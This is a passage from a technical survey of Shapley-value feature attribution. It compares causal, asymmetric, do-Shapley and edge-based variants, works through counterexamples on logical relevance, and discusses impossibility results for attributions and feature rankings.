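A causal graph represents this knowledge with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Judea Pearl's do-operator describes interventions on the graph. The intervention do(X = x) sets X to x regardless of its usual causes, which removes the arrows into X, while the variables that X affects respond as usual. Observing a value can therefore have different implications from setting it. For example, a wet pavement is evidence of rain unless we wet it ourselves with a hose.

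Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the operator to define the causal value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The causal Shapley value averages the model's output over the values the absent inputs would take if someone set the present ones in the world. The marginal version of Janzing and colleagues uses the same formula, but the intervention sets the software's input fields instead.

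### One arrow between two inputs

Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ with a coefficient of 0.8, so X₂ is 0.8X₁ plus independent noise. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 1 in the record to explain. One model returns x₂ and ignores x₁, and another does the reverse. The average output of each model is 0, and the output to explain is 1. The attributions to X₁ and X₂ are:

| Version | f = x₂ | f = x₁ |
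|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |

For f = x₂, setting X₁ to 1 raises the average of X₂ to 0.8. The causal dividends are 0.8 for X₁, 1 for X₂ and −0.8 for the pair, the same as the conditional ones. For f = x₁, the two versions differ because observing X₂ = 1 raises the expected value of X₁ to 0.8, but setting X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ at its average of 0. The causal dividends are 1 for X₁ and 0 for both X₂ and the pair.

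In the marginal and conditional rows, the two numbers swap when the model uses the other input, and they would stay the same if X₂ caused X₁ instead. Only the causal and asymmetric versions depend on which input is the cause. They give X₁ some credit in the model that uses only X₂, but give X₂ none in the model that uses only X₁.

The asymmetric version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so here the only order is X₁ then X₂. For f = x₂, X₂ therefore receives its own dividend of 1 plus the pair's whole dividend of −0.8, a total of 0.2, and X₁ keeps its own dividend of 0.8. The asymmetric version thus gives up the equal split, while the causal version keeps it but changes the dividends being split.

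### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each causal marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when the analyst fills in an input's value but leaves the distribution of the absent inputs unchanged. The indirect effect is the further change in the expected output when the intervention shifts that distribution.

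In the model f = x₁ + x₂ with the same graph, if X₁ arrives first, it adds 1 directly and another 0.8 by raising X₂. If it arrives second, X₂ is already fixed, so X₁ adds only its direct 1. Averaging over the two orders gives X₁ an attribution of 1.4, of which 1 is direct and 0.4 indirect, and X₂ receives 0.6. The marginal version gives each input 1 because it leaves out indirect effects by construction.

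Heskes and colleagues argue that indirect effects belong in an explanation. They draw on norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. Their example is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. A temperature of 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. The marginal version gives almost the same explanation for the predictions on two such days, because it compares the temperature with the average for the whole year.

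They then compare four causal graphs that could produce the same correlation between two inputs. In the numbers of the running example, with f = x₂, the attributions to X₁ and X₂ are:

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
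| Each affects the other | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The asymmetric column uses conditional averages, as in the original method. If a hidden variable, such as a genetic predisposition, causes both inputs, neither comes first, so the asymmetric version gives the same attributions as the conditional version and credits X₁ with an influence it does not have. Combining the restricted orders with the causal value function corrects this.

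Instead of drawing a complete causal graph, the analyst can sort the inputs into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. For the rental model, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then two variables that encode the season, then four weather variables. They approximated the distribution of the inputs with a multivariate normal.

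The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3. Both days were about 13°C. Temperature received most of the credit in the marginal attributions, and season received most of it in the asymmetric ones. In the causal attributions, both received credit, and the attributions differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural of the three, but acknowledge that only user studies could confirm that practitioners agree.

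The causal version can still produce unrealistic inputs. Setting the temperature to 30°C does not change the season, so the average includes hot days in January. Heskes and colleagues also treated the two season variables, the sine and cosine of the date, as sharing a hidden cause. Setting one then leaves the other free to vary, and most of the resulting pairs do not match any date.

### Letting causes arrive first

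Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2020 to use causal knowledge without changing the value function. Heskes and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who consider a chain of events over time tend to blame or credit the event that started it, which is consistent with giving the root cause full credit. They accept that the asymmetric approach may be preferable when the order in time is clear.

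They object that an arrow with no strength can change the result. For example, a network might compute the exclusive OR of two binary inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1/2, and knowing one input leaves it at 1/2. So when the output is 1, the only dividend is 1/2 for the pair, and each input receives 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero, the asymmetric attributions become 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, even though the data and the model stay the same. The causal attributions do not change.

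The equal split has a different weakness in causal chains. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it, and the model uses only the last. Setting any of them to 1 makes the output 1, so the chain behaves like an OR effect, which the causal version divides equally. The first variable receives 1/2 if the chain has two variables and 1/10 if it has ten, even though its influence on the output is the same. Recording more intermediate steps therefore reduces the original cause's credit. The asymmetric version always gives that cause full credit.

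### Attributing the outcome instead of the prediction

All of these attributions divide a model's output. A lender may instead want to divide the real outcome, such as whether the applicant repays. In 2022, Yonghan Jung, Jin Tian, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, which replace the model f with the outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Jung and colleagues with giving this measure an axiomatic foundation. The four usual axioms still apply because v still assigns one number to every coalition, but they are now about the world rather than the model. Efficiency makes the attributions add up to the expected outcome with every variable set to its observed value, minus the average outcome. The null player axiom gives zero to any variable without a directed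 path to the outcome, however much a predictive model relies on it. The noisy copy of website visits that misled the classifier in Flaxman and colleagues' experiment would therefore get zero.

The attributions do not add up to the difference between one person's actual outcome and the average, as Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. Suppose an employee earns $70,000, the average salary is $50,000, and people with her age, education and seniority would earn $62,000 on average. The do-Shapley values divide only the $12,000 between the two averages. If the influences outside the graph simply add to her salary, and no hidden variable affects both her salary and the other variables, the remaining $8,000 is attributed to noise. Without these assumptions, an analyst would need a counterfactual value function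 for the individual, which Parafita and colleagues leave to future research.

### When the data identify the effects

A do-Shapley value depends on the effects of interventions that may never have been carried out. Causal inference can sometimes estimate these effects from observational data instead. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables are enough to determine it.

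Parafita and colleagues use a graph in which age affects education, seniority and salary, education affects seniority and salary, and seniority affects salary. If age is the only common cause of education and salary, the effect of education is

E[ Y | do(education) ] = Σ P(age) E[ Y | education, age ],

where the sum runs over the ages in the whole population. Suppose half of the employees are under 40, and graduates earn an average of $40,000 if they are under 40 and $60,000 otherwise. If 80% of the graduates are in the older group, the average graduate earns $56,000. Giving everyone a degree would not change anyone's age, so the average would be $50,000. The formula uses only observed salaries, but weights them by the ages of all employees instead of those of graduates.

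A hidden common cause can make such a formula impossible. If family wealth affects both education and salary and nobody has recorded it, the same data could result from a large effect of education, a small one or none. Even when a formula exists, the data must contain the relevant combinations of inputs. If no one over 60 in the data has a degree, the average salary of graduates over 60 is unknown.

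The analyst must also know the graph, and correlations alone may not reveal it. The four graphs in the earlier table produce identical data, but the expected value of X₂ after setting X₁ to 1 is 0.8 in two of them and 0 in the others. Algorithms can recover arrows under further assumptions. DirectLiNGAM, for example, requires linear relationships and noise that is not normally distributed. In other cases, analysts rely on experts or experiments.

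For n variables, there are up to 2ⁿ interventions to identify. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the n interventions on single variables is enough. If each of these can be identified from the graph without assumptions about the form of the relationships, so can all the others. An analyst can therefore find out before starting the calculation whether hidden causes rule it out.

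### Estimating the effects with one model

Jung and colleagues derived a separate formula for each coalition, and each could require its own statistical models. Parafita and colleagues instead trained a single structural causal model. They gave it the assumed graph, fit its equations to the observational data, and used it to simulate any intervention.

If an effect is identifiable, the graph and the observed distribution determine it. Any model that has the correct graph and reproduces this distribution therefore gives the correct effect, even if its learned equations and hidden noise differ from those of the real process.

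Parafita and colleagues tested the approach 30 times on simulated data, for which they could calculate the correct attributions. Models that fitted the data better also produced better attributions. A linear model did badly, while flexible neural models came close to the correct values. One of the neural models also did well when they hid a common cause that did not prevent identification. But all the models received the correct graph, so the experiment measures estimation errors, not errors caused by a missing or reversed arrow. They acknowledge that their method is sensitive to such mistakes in the graph.

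The graph can also reduce the number of interventions to simulate. If A affects Y only through B, setting A makes no difference once B is fixed, so v(AB) = v(B). The dividend of A and B together then cancels the dividend of A alone, as −0.8 cancelled 0.8 in the running example. Parafita and colleagues remove such blocked variables from each coalition and reuse the stored result for the smaller coalition. In random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of appearing, the share of coalitions left to evaluate approached 10% as the graphs grew to 20 variables. With 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, the saving was smaller, and explaining one case took 21 minutes instead of 26.

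Witter and colleagues turn this shortcut into an exact calculation. They group all coalitions that must have the same value and calculate the total Shapley weight of each group, so each group needs only one simulation. For a simple chain of 20 variables, 21 groups replace more than a million coalitions. When there are too many groups to simulate them all, their sampling method avoids simulating the same group twice. They report errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods as the number of simulations approaches the number of groups.

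The saving arises only when some variables affect the outcome entirely through others. A predictive model usually receives all its inputs directly, so no input can block another and every coalition may have a different value. These methods are therefore more useful for explaining an outcome than an ordinary model.

### When the outcome causes an input

Many models predict a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Setting a symptom doesn't change the disease, so do-Shapley values give the symptoms no credit. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a measure for such cases and introduce it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. The patient's glucose level is

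85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 × (1 if diabetic, 0 if not) + noise.

Breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes and, on its own, carries no information about it. But it does affect how to interpret the glucose level. In the example, a patient with a reading of 125 has about a 96% probability of diabetes after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate, but a probability close to zero after 100 grams, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

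Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and observing it makes the causes informative about each other even if they are otherwise independent. Martin and Haufe avoid it by intervening on the context while still observing the feature of interest. The contribution of feature X_j in the context S is

E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ].

They average these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level by hand gives no information about its causes, so the amount of carbohydrate remains uninformative and receives zero. The glucose level receives all the credit, including credit for being more accurate once breakfast is known.

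This solution does not define a cooperative game. Its formula treats X_j differently from the members of S, so a coalition S has no single value v(S). Without that value, there are no dividends to divide equally, and the attributions need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. Martin and Haufe argue that the unequal treatment is necessary because intervening on every feature would remove the information that symptoms carry, while observing every feature would bring back the bias.

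They also compare their measure with the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which give a large breakfast a negative attribution. They count this as an error, and it is one if the question is what raises the risk of diabetes. But a good diagnostic model lowers its prediction when the breakfast was larger and the glucose level is the same, so the negative attribution correctly describes the model.

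In an experiment with 3,000 random linear models, Martin and Haufe used DirectLiNGAM to learn the causal graphs from simulated data. They measured how much the coefficient of one feature changed when they added a second as context. If the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. The data met the algorithm's assumptions, so learning the graphs was easier than it would often be in practice.

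In a simulated medical data set, conditional Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the new measure reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also applied it to measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. For the protein PKC, the conditional attributions were mixed or negative, while the new ones kept the slight positive association that PKC alone has with the target. No correct attributions exist for the protein data, so this case shows only that the choice of method affects results outside simulations.

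### Crediting arrows instead of inputs

A variable can affect an output along several paths, and a single attribution combines their effects. Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to its variables. An analyst can then see how much of income's effect on a prediction is direct and how much passes through savings. Sun and colleagues object that the credit can start only at variables with no causes in the graph. In the running example, X₂ depends on both X₁ and its own noise, and Shapley Flow would not credit X₂ for the effect of that noise.

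An alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players. An edge intervention fixes the value that passes along one arrow without intervening on the others. For example, savings could respond to the applicant's actual income while the model receives a random income. The method adds the arrows in every order that puts those leading into a variable before those leading out of it. A variable's attribution is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

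Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with X₁ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, X₂ equal to X₁ plus another draw from the same range, and an output equal to the larger of the two. They explain the output at X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, and count the output as 0 when nothing is set. The causal version gives X₁ and X₂ attributions of 3/4 and 5/4. DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2, because setting X₁ to 1 already raises X₂, and so the output, to 3/2 on average. The asymmetric version would give the same result here, so the example doesn't show that DAG-SHAP has an advantage over it.

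The two methods do give different attributions for the exclusive-OR model. If an arrow of zero strength runs from X₁ to X₂, the arrow from X₂ to the output comes after the arrow from X₁ to the output in two of the three permitted orders. DAG-SHAP therefore divides the joint effect of 1/2 into 1/6 for X₁ and 1/3 for X₂. This split is less extreme than 0 and 1/2, but it still differs from the 1/4 each that the inputs would receive without the arrow, even though the arrow has no effect.

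Sun and colleagues measured the average error of several methods against a benchmark:

| Data, with a neural network as the model | DAG-SHAP | Causal | Marginal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, four inputs | 6.84 | 58.75 | 19.80 | 78.92 |
| Census income | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Wages of young men | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 1.76 |

Sun and colleagues created the benchmark by splitting each cause into copies, one for each outgoing arrow, and calculating asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies. Once every variable has a single outgoing arrow, ordering the variables is the same as ordering the arrows. The benchmark is therefore DAG-SHAP in another form, so DAG-SHAP's low errors confirm that it was implemented correctly, not that it was the right method to choose. The other methods' errors indicate how far those methods depart from Sun and colleagues' idea of a desirable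 attribution.

### Dividing the effect of several actions

Some causal attributions are hard to interpret because they involve setting a person's age or the season, which has no clear practical meaning. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, avoid this by using actions as the players, each with a specified baseline and target level. v(S) is the expected outcome for people with given characteristics if the actions in S are set to their target levels and the others to their baselines. The Shapley value then divides the combined effect of all the actions among them.

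Their Causal Attribution Score divides the absolute Shapley value of an action by the sum of the absolute values for all actions. This makes people with large and small effects easier to compare, but it hides the direction of each effect. If one programme raises a person's savings by $5,000 and another lowers them by the same amount, each scores 50%, although their combined effect on savings is zero. Georgiades and Varnava therefore also define a signed score and warn against choosing actions by the score alone.

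In simulations with three actions and known effects, the method's scores had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for scores based on each action's effect alone. The advantage grew when the actions interacted more strongly and vanished when they did not interact. The known scores used to measure the error were themselves based on the Shapley value, so the simulations show that the method can estimate an equal split from data, but not that people should credit actions equally for their joint effect.

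The two real data sets each contained only one treatment, so there was nothing to divide among actions. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan in one and a bonus for unemployed workers who found a job in the other. Georgiades and Varnava instead estimated how the treatment effect varied between people and applied TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to those estimates. Having exactly one dependant ranked thirteenth among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect.

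The ranking is less certain than it looks because the estimates behind it varied between runs. In the run that Georgiades and Varnava explained, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 for a typical person in the bonus experiment. When they repeated the estimation five times, it averaged −0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.120. TreeSHAP explained the fitted estimates almost exactly, but it could not correct errors in them, and its attribution to having a dependant does not show what would happen if that feature were changed. The attributions again describe a model's predictions, here of a treatment effect.

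## How the attributions compare with other standards of relevance

The null player axiom gives zero credit to an input that never changes the value of v. Readers of an attribution usually want to know something else, such as whether the decision would have been the same without the input. A definition of relevance that does not use v allows an independent check of the attributions, because inputs that are relevant by that definition should get credit and the others should get none.

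### Inputs that no sufficient set needs

One definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input from it breaks the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Suppose a bank approves everyone who has a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, each is sufficient on its own, so both inputs are relevant. An input can be irrelevant to one prediction even though the model uses it for others.

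In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, published the same year, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a four-input function in which an irrelevant input gets the largest attribution. It is easiest to picture as an alarm with three sensors (inputs 1 to 3) and a power switch (input 4). The alarm sounds, giving an output of 1, if the power is on and exactly two sensors detect something:

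| Sensors 1, 2, 3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction to explain is the last entry in the bottom row, where every input is 1 and the alarm is silent. The three sensors are sufficient for the silence, because the alarm never sounds when all three detect something. A set that leaves out a sensor is not sufficient, because the alarm could sound if only that sensor detected nothing. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1, 2, 3}, so the power switch is irrelevant.

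To calculate v(S), Huang and Marques-Silva average the output over all values of the absent inputs, treating every combination as equally likely. The results depend only on how many sensors are in the coalition and whether the power switch is:

| Number of sensors present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v without input 4 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| v with input 4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dividend without input 4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −3/16 |
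| Dividend with input 4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −3/16 |

The two rows of dividends match because adding input 4 to a coalition always doubles v. Dividing each dividend equally gives

φ(4) = 3/16 + 3 × (1/16)/2 − 3 × (1/16)/3 − (3/16)/4 = 11/64,

or about 0.172. Each sensor receives

1/16 − 2 × (1/16)/2 + (1/16)/2 − (3/16)/3 − 2 × (1/16)/3 − (3/16)/4 = −23/192,

or about −0.120. The four attributions add up to −3/16, the difference between the actual output of 0 and the average output. The power switch has the largest attribution in absolute terms, although the alarm would have been just as silent with the power off.

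Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for every number of inputs from four up. To find out how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible records. Across all functions and records, this happened in only about 10% of predictions, and an irrelevant input ranked first in fewer than 0.2%.

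Most of these functions don't resemble models that anyone would train. The first paper by Huang and Marques-Silva also includes a more realistic test on decision trees trained on six public data sets, each with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. Irrelevant inputs outranked relevant ones in 3% to 59% of predictions, depending on the data set. The problem therefore also occurs in trained models, though much more often in some than in others.

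### Models with numerical outputs

The alarm example treats the classes 0 and 1 as numbers to average, and a critic might suspect that this causes the trouble. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond with models that predict numbers. They extend the definition of relevance by counting two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold. Their simplest example has two inputs and a constant α, which can be any number except zero:

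| x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 − 6α | 1 + 2α | 1 | 1 |

The record to explain has both inputs equal to 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so with a small enough threshold, input 1 is relevant and input 2 is not. The average output is 1 − α with both inputs absent, 1 with only input 1 present, and 1 + α with only input 2 present. The dividends are α for input 1, 2α for input 2 and −2α for the pair. When the pair's dividend is split equally, input 1 receives α − α = 0 and input 2 receives 2α − α = α, so the irrelevant input receives all the credit.

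Létoffé and colleagues point out that the misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large, since α has no upper limit. But α only sets the scale of the outputs. For positive α, the outputs range from 1 − 6α to 1 + 2α, so the misplaced credit is always an eighth of that range.

A more important extension is a Lipschitz-continuous model with the same four values of v. Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a model's output can change as its inputs change, and researchers often impose it to protect models against small, deliberate alterations of the input. Létoffé and colleagues also outline how to smooth the model so that it has as many derivatives as desired. Neither property removes the problem, because the values of v are averages, and a smooth function can have the same averages as a jagged one.

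### What the counterexamples count against

A different v removes the problem in these examples, so they do not show that the equal division is at fault. Let v(S) be 1 if coalition S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, {1, 2, 3} then has a dividend of 1 and every other coalition has a dividend of 0, so each sensor receives 1/3 and the power switch receives nothing. In the example with α, input 1 receives 1 and input 2 receives 0.

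This holds for every model. Adding inputs to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no marginal contribution is negative. A relevant input belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and adding it to the other members of that set raises v from 0 to 1, so its attribution is positive. Conversely, if adding an input makes a coalition sufficient, the enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient set that includes that input, so that input is relevant. The irrelevant inputs are therefore exactly the null players, and the null player axiom gives them zero.

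In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a new value function could repair the Shapley value for an important class of Boolean circuits. Their reason was that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits, so nobody expects a fast general method for calculating attributions that are zero exactly when an input is irrelevant. Such attributions could still exist. The paper proposes listing all the minimal sufficient sets and scoring each input by how often it appears in them, with more weight on small sets, although the number of sets can be exponential. By December 2024, Létoffé and colleagues could cite two further papers from their group on correcting the scores.

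The corrected attributions show which inputs guaranteed the alarm's silence, while the original ones show how its chance of sounding changes as someone learns the inputs one at a time. With every input unknown, that chance is 3/16, and learning that the power is on raises it to 3/8. The power switch's original positive attribution correctly describes this increase.

Logical relevance also ignores how much an input matters. Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs returns 1 if input 1 is 1 and at least one of the other 19 is also 1. When every input is 1, each minimal sufficient set contains input 1 and one other input, so all 20 inputs are relevant. Yet fixing input 1 at 1 makes the output 1 for all but one of the 524,288 combinations of the other inputs. The Shapley value calculated from average outputs gives input 1 about 0.5 and the other 19 inputs a combined total of at most about 0.000002.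 For most purposes, these values are more informative than a list of 20 relevant inputs.

The logical test shares another weakness with the marginal value function in that both include every combination of inputs, even those that never occur. If the only exception to a rule is a 12-year-old with a driver's licence, age can be relevant solely because of that exception.

The counterexamples refute a common reading of the null player axiom. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives zero. A reader could easily take "the prediction" to mean the single prediction being explained, and the alarm example shows that the statement is false on that reading.

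### Several meanings of irrelevance

Sufficiency is only one of the standards that an attribution might have to meet. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify importance measures by what it means for a feature to have no importance:

| Standard | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the outcome |
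| Conditional statistical | it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known |
| Risk-based | leaving it out does not worsen the best achievable predictions |
| Causal | setting it does not change the distribution of the outcome |

A feature can be irrelevant by one of these standards and relevant by another. In the blood test example, the carbohydrate in a patient's breakfast is independent of diabetes but becomes informative about it once the glucose level is known. A similar conflict can arise in a fairness audit. Raskutti and colleagues note that demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected characteristic. A model that never uses the characteristic meets the functional standard but can still violate demographic parity if it uses inputs correlated with the characteristic. An attribution of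 zero to the characteristic therefore doesn't show that the model satisfies demographic parity.

### Effects that cancel

An input can receive an attribution of zero without being a null player, because its shares of positive and negative dividends can cancel. This can happen whichever value function the analyst uses, including a causal one.

One of the three-input functions in Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper illustrates this. Imagine that a bank has two credit checks, and input 1 determines which one counts. If input 1 is 1, the output is the result of the first check, which is input 2. If input 1 is 0, the output is the result of the second check, input 3. The inputs are independent of each other, none of them influences another, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The causal value function is then simply the average output over the absent inputs. For an applicant with all three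 inputs equal to 1, the values are:

| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividend | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting the first check helps if the applicant is known to have passed it, and makes a known pass on the second check irrelevant. Input 1 has a dividend of 1/4 with input 2 and −1/4 with input 3. It receives half of each, so its Shapley value is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0, while inputs 2 and 3 receive 3/8 and 1/8. If another applicant had passed only one of the checks, input 1 would decide the outcome. An analyst could detect the cancellation by adding the absolute values of input 1's shares, which total 1/4.

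A null player is an input that has no effect in any coalition. This condition is stronger than the causal standard in the table from Raskutti and colleagues, which concerns only the effect of setting the feature by itself. In the exclusive-OR example, setting either input alone does not change the distribution of the result, so both inputs are causally irrelevant by that standard. However, each has a causal Shapley value of 1/4 when the result is 1.

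Conversely, if the function with α described a real outcome, setting x₁ to 1 instead of 0 would raise the average outcome from 1 − 2α to 1. Input 1 would be causally relevant, but its causal Shapley value would be zero. A zero attribution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for causal irrelevance in this sense.

### How a model responds to changed inputs

People often use attributions to guess what would happen if an input changed. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no complete and linear attribution method can do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves around the record. A complete method satisfies efficiency, and a linear one satisfies additivity and scales with the model. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

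A small construction shows why the Shapley value is subject to this limit. Let x be an input that is independent of the others and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with a value of 1/2 in the record to explain. Define

g(x) = 6x² + x − 2.

This function is zero at x = 1/2, and its average over all values of x is also zero. Adding g to a model f or subtracting it therefore leaves every v(S) unchanged, because g contributes its value at 1/2 if x is present and its average if x is absent. So f + g and f − g have the same Shapley values for this record.

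The two models respond very differently to a change in x. The slope of g at 1/2 is 7, so the slopes of f + g and f − g differ by 14 there. Raising x from 1/2 by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.14 relative to the second. If f is nearly flat in x, increasing the output requires raising x in the first model and lowering it in the second.

A different division rule would not help, because the two models have the same v(S) for every S, and therefore the same dividends. The information is lost earlier, when the analyst averages over x. Anyone who needs to know how the output responds to x can find out by changing x and running the model again.

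### Rankings that change with retraining

Many users ignore the exact attributions and look only at the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties when features are interchangeable enough:

- Faithful: the ranking agrees with the importance of the features in the model.
- Stable: retraining the model does not change the ranking.
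- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

Importance here means a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute Shapley value across many records. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property. This property holds if, for some pair of features, one training run can produce a model in which the first feature matters more and another run can produce a similarly good model in which the second does. A faithful ranking must put the first feature ahead for one model and the second ahead for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so the only way to avoid this conflict is to report a tie.

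The logic is sound, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But the assumption may not hold, and correlation alone does not guarantee it. If income contributes much more than a correlated feature in every training run, their order never changes. The assumption also requires repeated training to produce different models. Ridge regression has a single best solution for a given data set and penalty, so repeated fits produce the same model and ranking, and any instability would have to come from new data.

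Caraker and colleagues say that rankings can flip up to 50% of the time. That maximum occurs when each of two features is equally likely to come first. If one feature comes first in a fraction p of training runs, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 1/2 but 18% when p is 0.9. Of the 77 public data sets they surveyed, 68% had unstable rankings.

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequally different training methods distribute importance among equally useful features. In gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another, the first feature chosen captures the signal it shares with correlated features, leaving less to attribute to them in later trees. For a correlation of ρ, they derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the first feature and that of a correlated feature, or about 2.8 when ρ is 0.8. A Lasso regression can drop the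 correlated feature altogether, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, the trees are built independently, and the inequality tends to average out.

These estimates need stronger assumptions than the impossibility proof does. The features must form groups in which every pair has the same correlation, and features in different groups must be independent. A feature's importance must also be proportional to how often the model uses it, for example to the number of splits on it in a tree. Real data rarely fit this description closely. Lean can confirm that the formulas follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold.

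Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting ties. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of the gap across models. They suggest using at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models, which gives about a 5% chance of ordering the features wrongly if the errors are normally distributed. A gap of σ/2 requires 11 models, and a gap of σ/10 requires 271. If the features are exactly interchangeable, no number of models is enough to order them correctly.

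This instability comes from the choice among models that predict about equally well. For one trained model and one value function, the Shapley values are fixed, so the instability is not an objection to dividing dividends equally. Caraker and colleagues also say that their result is not a criticism of SHAP.

### Interpreting a zero, a sign or a ranking

A non-zero attribution supports a firmer conclusion than a zero. A non-zero Shapley value proves that the model uses the input if it is calculated exactly with a fixed baseline or the marginal value function. A non-zero conditional Shapley value does not prove this. A non-zero do-Shapley value implies that the input has a causal path to the outcome, if the causal graph is correct.

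An input's attribution and dividends can all be zero even though the model uses it. If the model were g(x) = 6x² + x − 2, for example, the attribution and every dividend would be zero at x = 1/2, although x is the only input. To test whether a model uses an input, an analyst should vary that input across many records while holding the other inputs fixed.

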